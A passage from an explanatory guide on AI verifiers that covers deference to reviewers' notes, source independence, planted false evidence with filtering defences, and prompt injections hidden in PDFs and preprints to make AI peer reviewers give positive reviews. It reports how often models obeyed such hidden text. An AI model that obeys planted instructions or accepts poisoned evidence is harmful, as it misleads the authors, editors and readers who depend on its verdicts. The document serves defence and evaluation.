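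These correlations are weak and don't show that longer investigation causes the errors. Harder tasks may take more turns and also leave the answer less certain. A verifier that finds evidence against the note may also keep checking before it accepts the note anyway. Still, the results give little reason to expect that telling a Claude verifier to look harder would be enough to prevent the errors.

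### Why ignoring every note has a cost

A note can also correct a verdict. In one case, an agent claimed that a film appeared on a director's list of favourites, but the website blocked access to the list. Without a note, the verifier accepted the claim as plausible and passed the work. When given a note that the work was incomplete, the verifier found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film, and correctly failed the work.

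About a third of the helpful changes came from a better investigation. In another 38% the verifier reconsidered evidence it already had, and in 29% it deferred to a note that happened to be right.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The last column of this table applies their rates to 1,000 claims, assuming the verifier is normally right on 800 and a note contradicts it every time.

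| Remedy | Correct verdicts spoiled (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) | Net change per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 | −84 |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5 | 12 | −16 |
| Cite evidence for every requirement | 16 | 19 | −90 |
| Guidelines drawn from the verifier's past runs | 8 | 13 | −38 |
| Second model call to review each "fail" verdict | 16 | 29 | −70 |

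The one-line warning removed more than half of the helpful corrections but still gave the best result, because far more of the verifier's initial verdicts were correct than wrong, and the warning protected the correct ones. Requiring citations did slightly worse than no remedy. This is understandable, since the verifier in the database example could cite the evidence and then give a verdict that contradicted it.

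Whether the warning is better than no remedy depends on how reliable the notes are. In this calculation, a note that contradicts the verifier is right 20% of the time. If such notes were right 60% of the time, the verifier would gain 108 correct verdicts per 1,000 with no remedy and 52 with the warning. The two options do equally well when contradicting notes are right about 42% of the time. A developer with a careful human reviewer may therefore lose accuracy by telling the verifier to ignore the reviewer. The calculation assumes that the verifier follows true and false notes equally readily. The warning may also work less well on kinds of opinion it wasn't written for.

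### An earlier score can shape the search

Hiding an opinion only at the last step may be too late. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions, in which a language model judges each case after seeing a risk score from another model. They kept the evidence identical and changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90.

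On real transactions, this change reversed the verdict every time for all four models tested with the system's standard prompt. Following the score was partly reasonable there, because the prompt told the models to match their verdict to the risk level and the evidence consisted of anonymous numbers that a language model can't interpret. On cases with readable facts that clearly contradicted the score, the larger Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion parameters, followed the score in 16% of calls, compared with 96% for the eight-billion-parameter version that the system used.

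Chaughule and colleagues then hid the score from the model that gives the verdict, but the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it and had searched differently as a result. Traces of that search, such as the number of wallet lookups and the tool errors, still predicted whether a legitimate transaction had a high or a low score, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A developer who wants an independent verdict therefore has to hide the earlier opinion before the search begins.

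### Leading and neutral queries

The claim under test can also influence what a verifier sees. If a query contains the suspected answer, the model that reads the image may simply agree with it. A neutral query asks for the same fact without giving the answer away:

| Leading query | Neutral query |
|---|---|
| Is the graph a parabola? | What is the shape of the graph? |
| Is the zip code of the mailing address 89104? | What is the zip code of the mailing address? |
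| Does the table confirm that sales rose in 2024? | What were sales in 2023 and 2024? |

*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that uses such queries to check solutions to visual maths problems one step at a time. For each step, the verifier plans what to check and can send a question to a separate vision-language model, which receives the image and the question but not the solution. The verifier then compares the reply with the step.

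In one example, a solution step adds up a product's sales from a heatmap. The verifier queries the sales in stores A to D and receives 119, 177, 116 and 159. These add up to 571, as the solution states, so the verifier marks the step correct.

The table compares the F1 scores, out of 100, of TIM-PRM and the models it started from. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

| Model | Judging each step | Finding the first wrong step |
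|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |

The larger model barely improved at judging steps in general but became clearly better at finding the first error. Kuang and colleagues never compared neutral queries with leading ones, so it is unknown how much of this improvement comes from neutral queries. The training also taught the models to find errors, and giving more weight to solutions that contained errors alone raised one score from 56.7 to 60.3. A model with 30 billion parameters also answered the questions, and the 8B verifier asked one on only about a fifth of the steps.

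Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, tested a vision model with two billion parameters on only 40 claims about one animated film. Kumar showed the model a frame with each claim and asked whether the frame supported it. The model accepted all 40, including one about a blue car, although the film has no cars.

In the alternative design, the vision model described the frame without seeing the claim, and a small model trained to compare two texts checked whether the description supported the claim. This design rejected 11 of the 14 claims answering questions with a false premise, and the other three turned out to be true. It rejected none of the 19 claims answering ordinary factual questions.

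The comparison step mattered as much as the neutral description. When a general language model compared the claims with the same kind of description, it rejected all 40 claims under a strict prompt and none under a softer one. The paper's tables also contain two different figures for the share of claims the final design rejected overall, 68% in one place and 30% in another.

A verifier usually needs a specific question, because a general description can leave out the detail that decides the claim. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a way to write such a question for medical images. One stage receives the competing answers but not the image, and writes a question that would distinguish them. Another receives the image and the question but neither answer. A final stage matches the observation to the answers without being told which one is under test. As a precaution, the instructions in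 *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) require the model that reads the image to report blur or darkness and lower its confidence.

Even a neutral-looking question can contain a false premise. "What colour is the car?" assumes that there is a car, so the verifier should first ask which vehicles are visible. A verifier can also still defer after asking a neutral question. In the database example, the verifier had the right row count but still marked the work as failed.

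### When sources disagree

Before weighing two sources, the verifier has to check whether they conflict. They may differ only because one is more detailed, uses a different definition or describes an earlier date. A report of 200 employees in 2023 doesn't contradict a report of 240 in 2025.

If the conflict is real, counting sources is a poor way to settle it, because many of them may repeat the same original report. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a source is k times as likely to report a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. For n independent sources that all report it,

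odds after = odds before × kⁿ

In a hypothetical case, a verifier starts with even odds that a claim is true, and each independent report supporting the claim multiplies those odds by 4. Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two of the reports are copies of the third, the odds should be only 4 to 1, or 80%, so a verifier that counts the copies separately is far too confident.

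*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups sources by the origin of their evidence. Identical wording, the same unusual numbers or a shared credit to a news agency suggest a common origin. Two reporters who interviewed witnesses separately count as independent, even if they covered the same event. An article that summarises other outlets' reports adds no new origin.

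They examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All of the answers had already passed an automatic check of their content. The researchers applied a series of further checks to how each answer used its sources, and stopped at the first failure:

| First problem found | Answers |
|---|---|
| No valid citation for the main claim | 23 |
| Only one supporting source | 4 |
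| Several sources with a single origin | 85 |
| Conflict between sources overlooked | 32 |
| Evidence overstated, understated or not attributed to specific sources | 25 |
| Sources weighed badly | 2 |
| No problem | 85 |

A third of the answers appeared to have several confirmations but had only one. Of the 54 answers that reached the conflict check and had conflicting sources, 32 did not address the conflict and only five passed every check. The answers are mostly in Chinese and come from one service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

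Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,160 examples to test whether models can detect these problems. A model has to identify the first failed check or report that none failed. GLM-5.3-Flash scored highest of the models tested, with 86.6% correct. GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.6% at its low reasoning setting and 50.1% at its high one, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Training raised a small model's score (Qwen3-4B) from 38.3% to 83.9%. Human experts had removed 332 examples on which they disagreed with the labels, so real cases are probably harder.

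They then used the trained model's scores as a reward for another model that writes answers from a fixed set of documents. The answers' average score on the seven-point scale, as graded by a separate model, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of that gain came from adding citations, since answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20 out of 512. Independence improved less. Among answers that reached the independence check, the share that failed it fell from 43% to 35%.

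#### Date and authority

Under Zhao and colleagues' criteria, newer sources outrank older ones for facts that change quickly. Official documents rank highest, followed by research institutions, news media, company statements and personal blogs. Sources that confirm a fact outrank sources that predict it. A model can pass by stating that the available evidence can't settle the conflict.

A fixed ranking of sources is only a starting point. Company statements rank below news media, which makes sense for a claim that a product is safe. For a company's revenue, though, the company's accounts are the better source, because the news report probably got its figure from them. A new page may also repeat an old figure, so the relevant date is when someone established the fact, not when the page was published.

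In the zip code example, suppose three online directories copied 89706 from the complaint form, but the agency's current contact page gives 89701 for the same office. Four sources then give 89706 and one gives 89701, but the directories add no independent evidence. The form and the contact page are both official, and the contact page is newer, so a claim that people should now write to 89706 is probably refuted. A claim that the form gives 89706 is still supported. The verifier therefore has to distinguish claims about the form's contents from claims about the office's current zip code.

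Zhao and colleagues measure how well an answer uses its documents, not whether the answer is true. An answer can pass all their checks even if every document is wrong. Someone may also have falsified a source.

### A procedure for the verdict step

No study has tested this procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a failure in the experiments above.

1. **Hide earlier opinions before the search begins.** Remove reviewers' verdicts, risk scores and the verdicts of other models from the prompts for both the search and the verdict.
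2. **Ask neutral questions.** Send the image or page to a model that can't see the answer under test, and save its reply before comparing the two.
3. **Group the sources by origin.** Count each origin once, and treat sources of unknown origin as possible copies.
4. **Check each apparent conflict.** Compare the dates, definitions and scope. If the conflict is real, record which source supports which position and give a reason for preferring one.
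5. **Save a first verdict.** Include the evidence for it. If no source is clearly better, abstain.
6. **Reveal earlier opinions in a separate call, as points to check.** "Check whether all 200 rows are in the table" is better than "An expert found that the migration failed."
7. **Change the verdict only for a stated reason.** The verifier must cite new evidence or a specific mistake in its first reading. The reviewer's authority or confidence isn't enough. A strict automatic rule could also discard correct verdicts, as the validation rules did in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, so log every change that it blocks.
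8. **Send important unresolved disagreements to a person, and count them first.** Chaughule and colleagues tested a version of their system that did this whenever the model and a fixed rule disagreed. It sent 73% of legitimate transactions to a person with one model and all of them with another, which would overwhelm most teams.
9. **Test the procedure with true and false notes.** Use labelled claims and notes in both directions, and repeat some runs without a note to measure chance variation. Report the spoiled verdicts and the corrected ones separately, then estimate how often real notes are right before deciding how much influence to give them.

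## Guarding against planted and hidden content

Anyone who can write to the sources a verifier fetches evidence from can influence its verdict, including people who edit a public encyclopedia, run a website or wrote the document under review. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites earlier research in which getting malicious content into Wikipedia snapshots and other widely used collections cost less than $60.

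Planted content can be false evidence, which the verifier accepts as true, or an embedded instruction, which it follows. In the zip code example, a planted web page that puts the office in Las Vegas, 89104, would be false evidence. A hidden line in the PDF telling any AI system to prefer the first answer would be an embedded instruction. A defence against one often doesn't work against the other. Comparing ten sources can help a verifier catch a false address, but it can still follow an instruction in one of them. If it only ignores instructions in documents, it can still accept the false address.

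False evidence can change a verdict only if it reaches the evidence packet and the verifier then accepts it. Many earlier attacks produced text that ranked high in a search but read like gibberish, so a filter could catch it. Language models now write fluent passages that can both reach the packet and mislead the verifier. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the content of evidence, the collections that store it and the search that ranks it.

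### How much damage false evidence does

In November 2026, Qazi and colleagues planted false sentences in the evidence for two sets of fact-checked claims, RAWFC (three possible labels) and LIAR-RAW (six). A language model wrote five sentences for each claim, all supporting a wrong label. These sentences made up only 3.1% of the RAWFC evidence and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW evidence, but up to 35.2% of the top search results. The F1 score fell by as much as 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148.

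Both figures come from the worst of twelve combinations of claims, search model and number of results, each trained once. The smallest fall was 1.1%, and the largest on RAWFC was 15.2%. The LIAR-RAW verifier was weak to begin with, and 0.148 is close to the score expected from guessing at random among six labels.

Qazi and colleagues planted sentences only in the evidence for the verifier's training claims and left its test evidence clean. The verifier, a small text classifier, gave worse verdicts because it had learned from false evidence, which is a risk for anyone who trains a verifier on retrieved text. The experiment didn't test what happens when a verifier retrieves a planted page while checking a claim. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did, and its attack flipped fact-checking verdicts in 86% of attempts on average, with planted passages making up about one millionth of the collection.

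### GLAD: removing the passages that don't fit

GLAD, the defence that Qazi and colleagues propose, takes the top 20 sentences for a claim, gives each a suspicion score and keeps the 10 with the lowest scores. Half of the score depends on meaning and half on wording.

The meaning signal uses the lists of numbers that embedding search has already computed:

meaning suspicion = 1 − average similarity to the other 19 sentences

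A planted sentence has to resemble the claim for the search to find it, but it contradicts the genuine evidence around it. It should therefore be less similar to the other results than they are to each other.

For the wording signal, a program sorts the 20 sentences into three clusters by the words they share and treats the largest cluster as genuine:

wording suspicion = 0.6 · distance from the centre of the largest cluster + 0.4 · (1 − size of own cluster / 20)

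GLAD scores each sentence on two signals, its distance and the size of its cluster, which it rescales to run from 0 to 1 and averages. A sentence at a distance of 0.7 in a cluster of two scores 0.78, while one at a distance of 0.3 in the largest cluster, which has 15 sentences, scores 0.28.

Qazi and colleagues compared GLAD with two earlier filters. TrustRAG splits the results into two clusters by meaning and removes the smaller one. RAGDefender uses both wording and meaning, and treats the densest cluster as suspicious. The table gives the average F1 over five training runs and, in parentheses, the percentage of planted sentences each filter caught.

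| Claims and search model | Clean evidence | Planted, no filter | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 (68) | 0.507 (27) | 0.570 (85) |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 (72) | 0.533 (29) | 0.563 (86) |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 (55) | 0.151 (35) | 0.236 (72) |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 (54) | 0.137 (38) | 0.239 (70) |

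On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73–80% of the F1 lost to planted sentences, TrustRAG 47–70% and RAGDefender 3–8%. RAGDefender's reported detection accuracy was 94% against a different kind of attack, so a filter's results on one attack may not carry over to another. The RAWFC results are not reliable enough to rank the filters, because the planted sentences lowered F1 by only about 0.04 there, similar to the variation between training runs.

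GLAD's detection rates of 70–86% are also less impressive than they look, because it discards half of every result list, and discarding sentences at random would catch about 50% of the planted ones. The meaning signal alone caught 57–78%. The wording signal alone caught only 17–27%, so it mostly removed genuine evidence. Adding it to the meaning signal still improved detection, which Qazi and colleagues call unexpected. That result should be replicated on other data before anyone relies on it.

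On clean evidence, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs. But it could still harm claims that depend on one unusual passage without changing the average much. In the earlier example about Acme's founder, the passage that places Alder in France has little in common with the others, so GLAD might discard it. If planted passages outnumber genuine ones, the genuine ones become the outliers. The attack in this experiment was also easy to defend against, because the model that wrote the planted sentences had no information about GLAD.

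### Limiting sources, tracing origins and isolating instructions

Qazi and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that listed 53 attacks on fact-checking systems and found matching defences for fewer than a quarter. Their own tests cover only filters on search results. The strengths and drawbacks of the other defences described here are mostly inferences from how verifiers work.

**Source restrictions.** A developer can limit the verifier to sources that outsiders can't easily change, such as official registers or a reviewed archive. This blocks planted pages on unknown websites, but not a false edit that entered an approved source before the developer copied it. It also can't protect the verifier from the document under review, which the verifier has to read. On clean data, the restriction leaves the verifier with less evidence. Even the large web archives that Pavlíček and colleagues searched often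 lacked cited pages, and a shorter list of sources would probably lack more.

A verifier can limit the effect of repetition by grouping pages by origin, as it does for honest conflicts between sources, and counting each group once. In the earlier odds calculation, five planted pages from one person would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 if counted separately, but only to 4 to 1 if counted once. This fails when the verifier finds nothing to link the pages. In the experiment by Qazi and colleagues, the five sentences for each claim used different arguments, so shared wording would have been a poor clue to their common origin. Requiring two origins also makes the verifier abstain on true claims that only one genuine source reports.

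Lin (2026) argues in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that embedded instructions work because models can't tell them from ordinary document content. A developer can reduce the risk by having one model read the page and fill in a short form with fields such as an address and a page number. A program rejects anything that doesn't fit the form, and a second model gives the verdict from the form alone. An instruction on the page to prefer the first answer then never reaches the second model.

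This design doesn't stop false evidence, because a false zip code still fits the form. The first model may also follow the instruction and fill in the form wrongly. On clean data, the design requires an extra model call and loses any context that the form has no place for. Deleting all text that resembles an instruction would take less computation, but it would also remove genuine evidence from manuals, contracts and papers about AI security.

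### What a reader sees and what a program extracts

An embedded instruction is most useful to an attacker if people don't notice it, and PDFs make that possible. A PDF viewer draws text using its stored colour, size, position and font, so readers can't see text that is white on a white background, tiny, covered by an image or outside the page. A text extractor often collects this text anyway. A font can also display shapes that don't match the stored characters, so the reader sees different text from what the program extracts.

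A verifier can base its verdict on hidden text that no human reader has seen. But hidden text isn't always suspicious, since many scanned PDFs have an invisible layer of OCR text that makes them searchable.

The simplest protection is to give the verifier the page image, or OCR text made from that image, instead of the embedded text. This removes most hidden content, though software can sometimes read text too faint for people to see. It also brings back ordinary OCR errors.

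### The hidden instructions in research preprints

Nikkei Asia's report *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) described 17 arXiv preprints that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin then searched for similar wording and found 18 preprints. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, with major strengths and only trivial weaknesses. The true number may be higher, since authors could have removed the instructions before posting their papers publicly.

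One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden instruction as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral instruction, such as a request for an odd phrase, would be enough for a trap, while all of these instructions would have benefited the authors.

#### Did such instructions work?

The effect of a hidden instruction depends heavily on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid one instruction in each of 898 conference papers and had 12 models review the papers with and without it. For each model, they measured changes among the papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. With Gemini-3-Flash, the instruction raised the scores of about three quarters of these papers, and 63–69% reached at least 8, depending on the conference. With GPT-5.4, 9.5% of scores rose and 1.8% reached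 at least 8. Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, because papers selected for low first scores tend to score higher on a second review even without the instruction.

Results for the same model could also vary widely between papers. GPT-4o-mini raised 96% of the low scores for one conference and 26% for another. The wording and position of the instruction also affected the results.

The reviewer's request may override a hidden instruction. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average ratings from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own informal test, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the user asked for a negative or critical review. Results are also mixed outside peer review. Techdirt's *prompt injection* page reports hidden instructions in court filings in August 2026 and describes tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out such text and others didn't.

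None of these results shows whether the 18 preprints gained anything. That would depend on whether a reviewer gave the paper to a model, which model the reviewer used and what the reviewer asked for.

### Detecting hidden text

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that compares what a program extracts with what a reader sees:

1. The tool extracts the text in blocks and looks for wording similar to ten phrases typical of hidden instructions.
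2. It turns the part of the page around each suspicious block into an image and runs OCR on it.
3. It raises an alarm if the suspicious words appear in the extracted text but not in the OCR text.

Because of the third step, the tool doesn't flag visible instructions, such as the examples printed in Murray's paper. The comparison also works regardless of how the text is hidden. PhantomLint found the instruction in all 26 test files that Murray made with different hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions, which included CVs, preprints and web pages. On 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, it raised three false alarms, a rate of about 0.09%, all caused by OCR errors.

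PhantomLint's perfect detection rate may not hold for instructions with unusual wording. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for typical phrases, several of which are also on the tool's list. PhantomLint would also miss hidden false evidence, because a false number doesn't resemble an instruction.

PhantomLint is also slow. It took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, so 25,000 submissions would take about 20 days on one machine.

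In *CrackedPDFs*, released in July 2026, Thienpreecha and Subramanian test detectors that look in the file itself for signs of hidden content. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. For many of these, they also made a harmless counterpart from the same original, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a type of document. Their detector combines the extracted text with features of the file, such as text positions, font sizes and invisible characters.

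The detector caught 971 of 973 files with hidden instructions and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files (4.0%). Its accuracy on the matched pairs implies that nearly all the false alarms came from the harmless files in those pairs, about 8% of which were flagged. PromptGuard, a classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the files with hidden instructions. Detectors that used only the file's structure were also much weaker than the combined detector, so both text and structure contributed.

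A false alarm rate of 4% can overwhelm a team when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 PDFs contain hidden instructions. A detector with these rates would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 4,000 harmless files, so only one alarm in 41 would be real. PhantomLint's rate would produce about 92 false alarms, and roughly half of all its alarms would be real if it caught every instruction. The two tools ran on different files, so this comparison is approximate.

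The CrackedPDFs detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods absent from its training data. When instructions were spelled out as acrostics, it scored the harmful file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The test didn't cover scans, longer documents from real sources or attackers who adapt to the detector.

### What conferences and publishers have done since

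In July 2025, ICML added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* page that classifies a hidden prompt as misconduct if the author intends it to produce a favourable review, even though reviewers weren't allowed to use language models for their reviews. The organisers compare hiding such a prompt to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but didn't reject them, because the conference was about a week away. The tool PhantomLint found no real cases in the published papers. The authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

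The rules became stricter in 2026. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission by an author whose paper contains a hidden instruction, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. Li and colleagues report that ICLR, another machine learning conference, also classifies hidden instructions as research misconduct.

Conference organisers now use hidden instructions themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML hid an instruction in every submitted PDF to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. The organisers searched for these phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and a person checked every match. They found 795 reviews containing the phrases, written by 506 reviewers, and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

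These results show that text hidden in a PDF reaches AI-assisted reviews in practice. In ICML's tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The rate may be lower for instructions to change a verdict, because a model that includes a harmless phrase may still refuse to write a biased review.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, did the same in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. A detector can cause the same mistake, since an alarm doesn't show who added the text. Conferences that plant their own instructions should therefore scan the authors' original files.

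In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper that contained hidden prompts meant to sway AI peer review. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the paper had breached the publisher's editorial policies. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors had confirmed inserting the prompts. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the researcher Nick Brown found an instruction in a figure of a preprint. The later journal version doesn't contain it, so a scan of published articles alone would have missed it.

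### Influence without hidden text

Scanning for hidden text doesn't catch an author who influences the verdict through visible wording. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded paper abstracts without changing their scientific content. The strongest rewording raised ratings on a 10-point scale by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which rewriting whole papers added 0.45 points on average.

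GPT-5.4-mini had resisted Li and colleagues' hidden instructions well, and none of its low scores rose to 8. A model that doesn't follow instructions hidden in a document can therefore still be influenced by the document's style. A verifier that checks specific claims against outside evidence may be less susceptible than one that rates a whole paper, because flattering wording doesn't change whether a number matches its source.

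## Measuring the verifier and correcting the scores it produces

When a verifier grades another system, the verifier's errors affect that system's score. A developer can measure those errors on claims with known answers and, under some conditions, correct the score for them.

### Counting the errors

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a verifier is too lenient or too strict, so a test needs two error rates. The false pass rate is the share of unsupported claims the verifier accepts, and the false fail rate is the share of supported claims it rejects. When Qian and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to check each citation with one direct question, it accepted 90.6% of the supported claims and 22.8% of the unsupported ones. AtomCite, using the same model, accepted almost the same share of supported claims (90.4%), but its false pass rate was about a quarter as high.

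Abstentions need a column of their own, as in this invented test:

| True status | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 supported claims | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 unsupported claims | 5 | 75 | 20 |

The false pass rate is 5% and the false fail rate is 10%. The verifier is right on 155 of the 170 claims it decides (91%), which is 78% of all 200 claims. Reporting only the 91% can mislead, because a developer could raise it by making the verifier abstain on more hard claims. Claims that the available sources can't settle belong in a separate row, because abstention is the correct verdict for them.

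The test should also run several times. Three runs of AtomCite differed by only 0.33 points in accuracy, but individual verdicts can change even when overall accuracy is stable. The verifier built by Pavlíček and colleagues changed its verdict on identical requests, so it is also worth reporting how many claims received different verdicts across runs.

### How the tools change a score

AtomCite's results with Gemini show that a score can depend heavily on the verifier's tools. With page images, the verifier accepted 90.4% of the supported claims and about 28 of the 610 unsupported ones, a false pass rate of 4.6%. With plain OCR text, it accepted 59.7% of the supported claims and about 16 of the unsupported ones, or 2.6%. Neither false pass rate accounts for the few verdicts that Qian and colleagues excluded.

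Now suppose each version grades a system whose citations are truly supported 80% of the time. Let sensitivity be the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and specificity the share of unsupported claims that it doesn't accept. Then

reported rate = true rate · sensitivity + (1 − true rate) · (1 − specificity)

With page images, this is 0.80 · 0.904 + 0.20 · 0.046, or 73%. With OCR text, it is 0.80 · 0.597 + 0.20 · 0.026, or 48%. The graded system and the verifier's language model are the same in both cases, so the 25-point gap comes entirely from whether the verifier reads page images or OCR text.

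| | Page images | Plain OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Reported rate when 80% are supported | 73% | 48% |
| Reported rate when 60% are supported | 56% | 37% |

Grading with plain OCR also shrinks a true difference of 20 points between systems to 11. If a leaderboard graded the weaker system with page images and the stronger one with OCR text, the weaker system would score higher, 56% to 48%.

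*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect verifier overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. By the paper's formula, the verifier switches from overrating to underrating at a true rate of about 32% when it is given page images, and 6% when it is given plain OCR text. The OCR version therefore underrates almost any system a developer would consider using.

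### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With page images, the corrected score is (0.732 + 0.954 − 1) / (0.904 + 0.954 − 1), or 80%. With plain OCR text, it is (0.483 + 0.974 − 1) / (0.597 + 0.974 − 1), also 80%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

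In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a calibration set labelled by people. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the result. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² · s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² · s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

Here p is the reported rate on n graded citations and t is the corrected rate. Sensitivity s₁ is estimated from m₁ supported claims, and specificity s₀ from m₀ unsupported ones.

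If the verifier grades 1,000 citations and AtomCite's 928 claims serve as the calibration set, the 95% interval around the corrected score of 80% is about ±4 points with page images and ±9 with plain OCR text. Correction removes the weaker tool's bias but leaves its score less precise. Most of the calibration uncertainty here comes from estimating sensitivity, because most of the citations are supported, so labelling more supported claims would narrow the interval much more than labelling more unsupported ones.

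*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With only three errors, the true false pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 reported that 10% of pairs were similar (an invented figure), the corrected share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Measuring rare events requires a large calibration set, because even a low false pass rate can account for most of the reported cases.

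### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the verifier separates supported claims from unsupported ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. When it is close to 0, small errors in the estimates produce large changes in the corrected rate.

The correction also assumes that the error rates from the calibration set apply to the system being graded. Suppose 80% of citations are supported in each of two systems, but the second cites more tables, so the verifier accepts only 80% of its supported claims instead of 90.4%. Using the 90.4% rate to correct both scores would put the second system at 70% instead of 80%.

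Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that differences of this kind can be large. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In this case study, using one calibration for both models could produce an apparently confident result in favour of the worse one. A developer who compares systems should therefore label a sample from each, which removes much of the saving from using a verifier.

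The formula can't correct a score when the verifier reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a verifier that flagged no failures in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, so bounding the true failure rate required independent human labels. The units must also match, according to the paper. A developer who measures sensitivity per type of failure can't use it to correct a score that counts individual conversation turns. Similarly, error rates for single claims can't correct a score for whole reports.

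### Auditing the labels

A verifier's measured error rate is only as accurate as the labels used to compute it. The audit of AtomCite's test data reversed the ranking of two verifiers, so developers should have people check disputed labels before trusting a comparison.

For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. On the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. These percentages measure how often each verdict is correct, so unlike sensitivity and specificity, they depend on how many of the claims are supported. In the 80% example, 62% of the claims rejected by a verifier using plain OCR text would actually be supported, even though it accepts only 2.6% of unsupported claims.

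Auditing only the disputed labels favours the verifier, as happened with AtomCite, so the audit should also include a random sample of the undisputed ones. Auditing everything is rarely practical. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), 20 records of research agents' work contained about 8,800 actions and claims, and one pass through them took 25 to 50 person-hours.

Auditors can work without seeing the verdicts, as they did for AtomCite, or after reading the verifier's reasons. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts do both. They first label claims alone, then reconsider their labels over several rounds after reading the verdicts and reasons of different verifiers. They are told that both their own labels and the verifiers' verdicts contain mistakes. The verifiers' reasons can point to evidence that an expert missed, but a persuasive wrong reason could also change a correct label. Keeping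 the original labels makes it possible to check how often that happened.

### Seven errors in 720 checks

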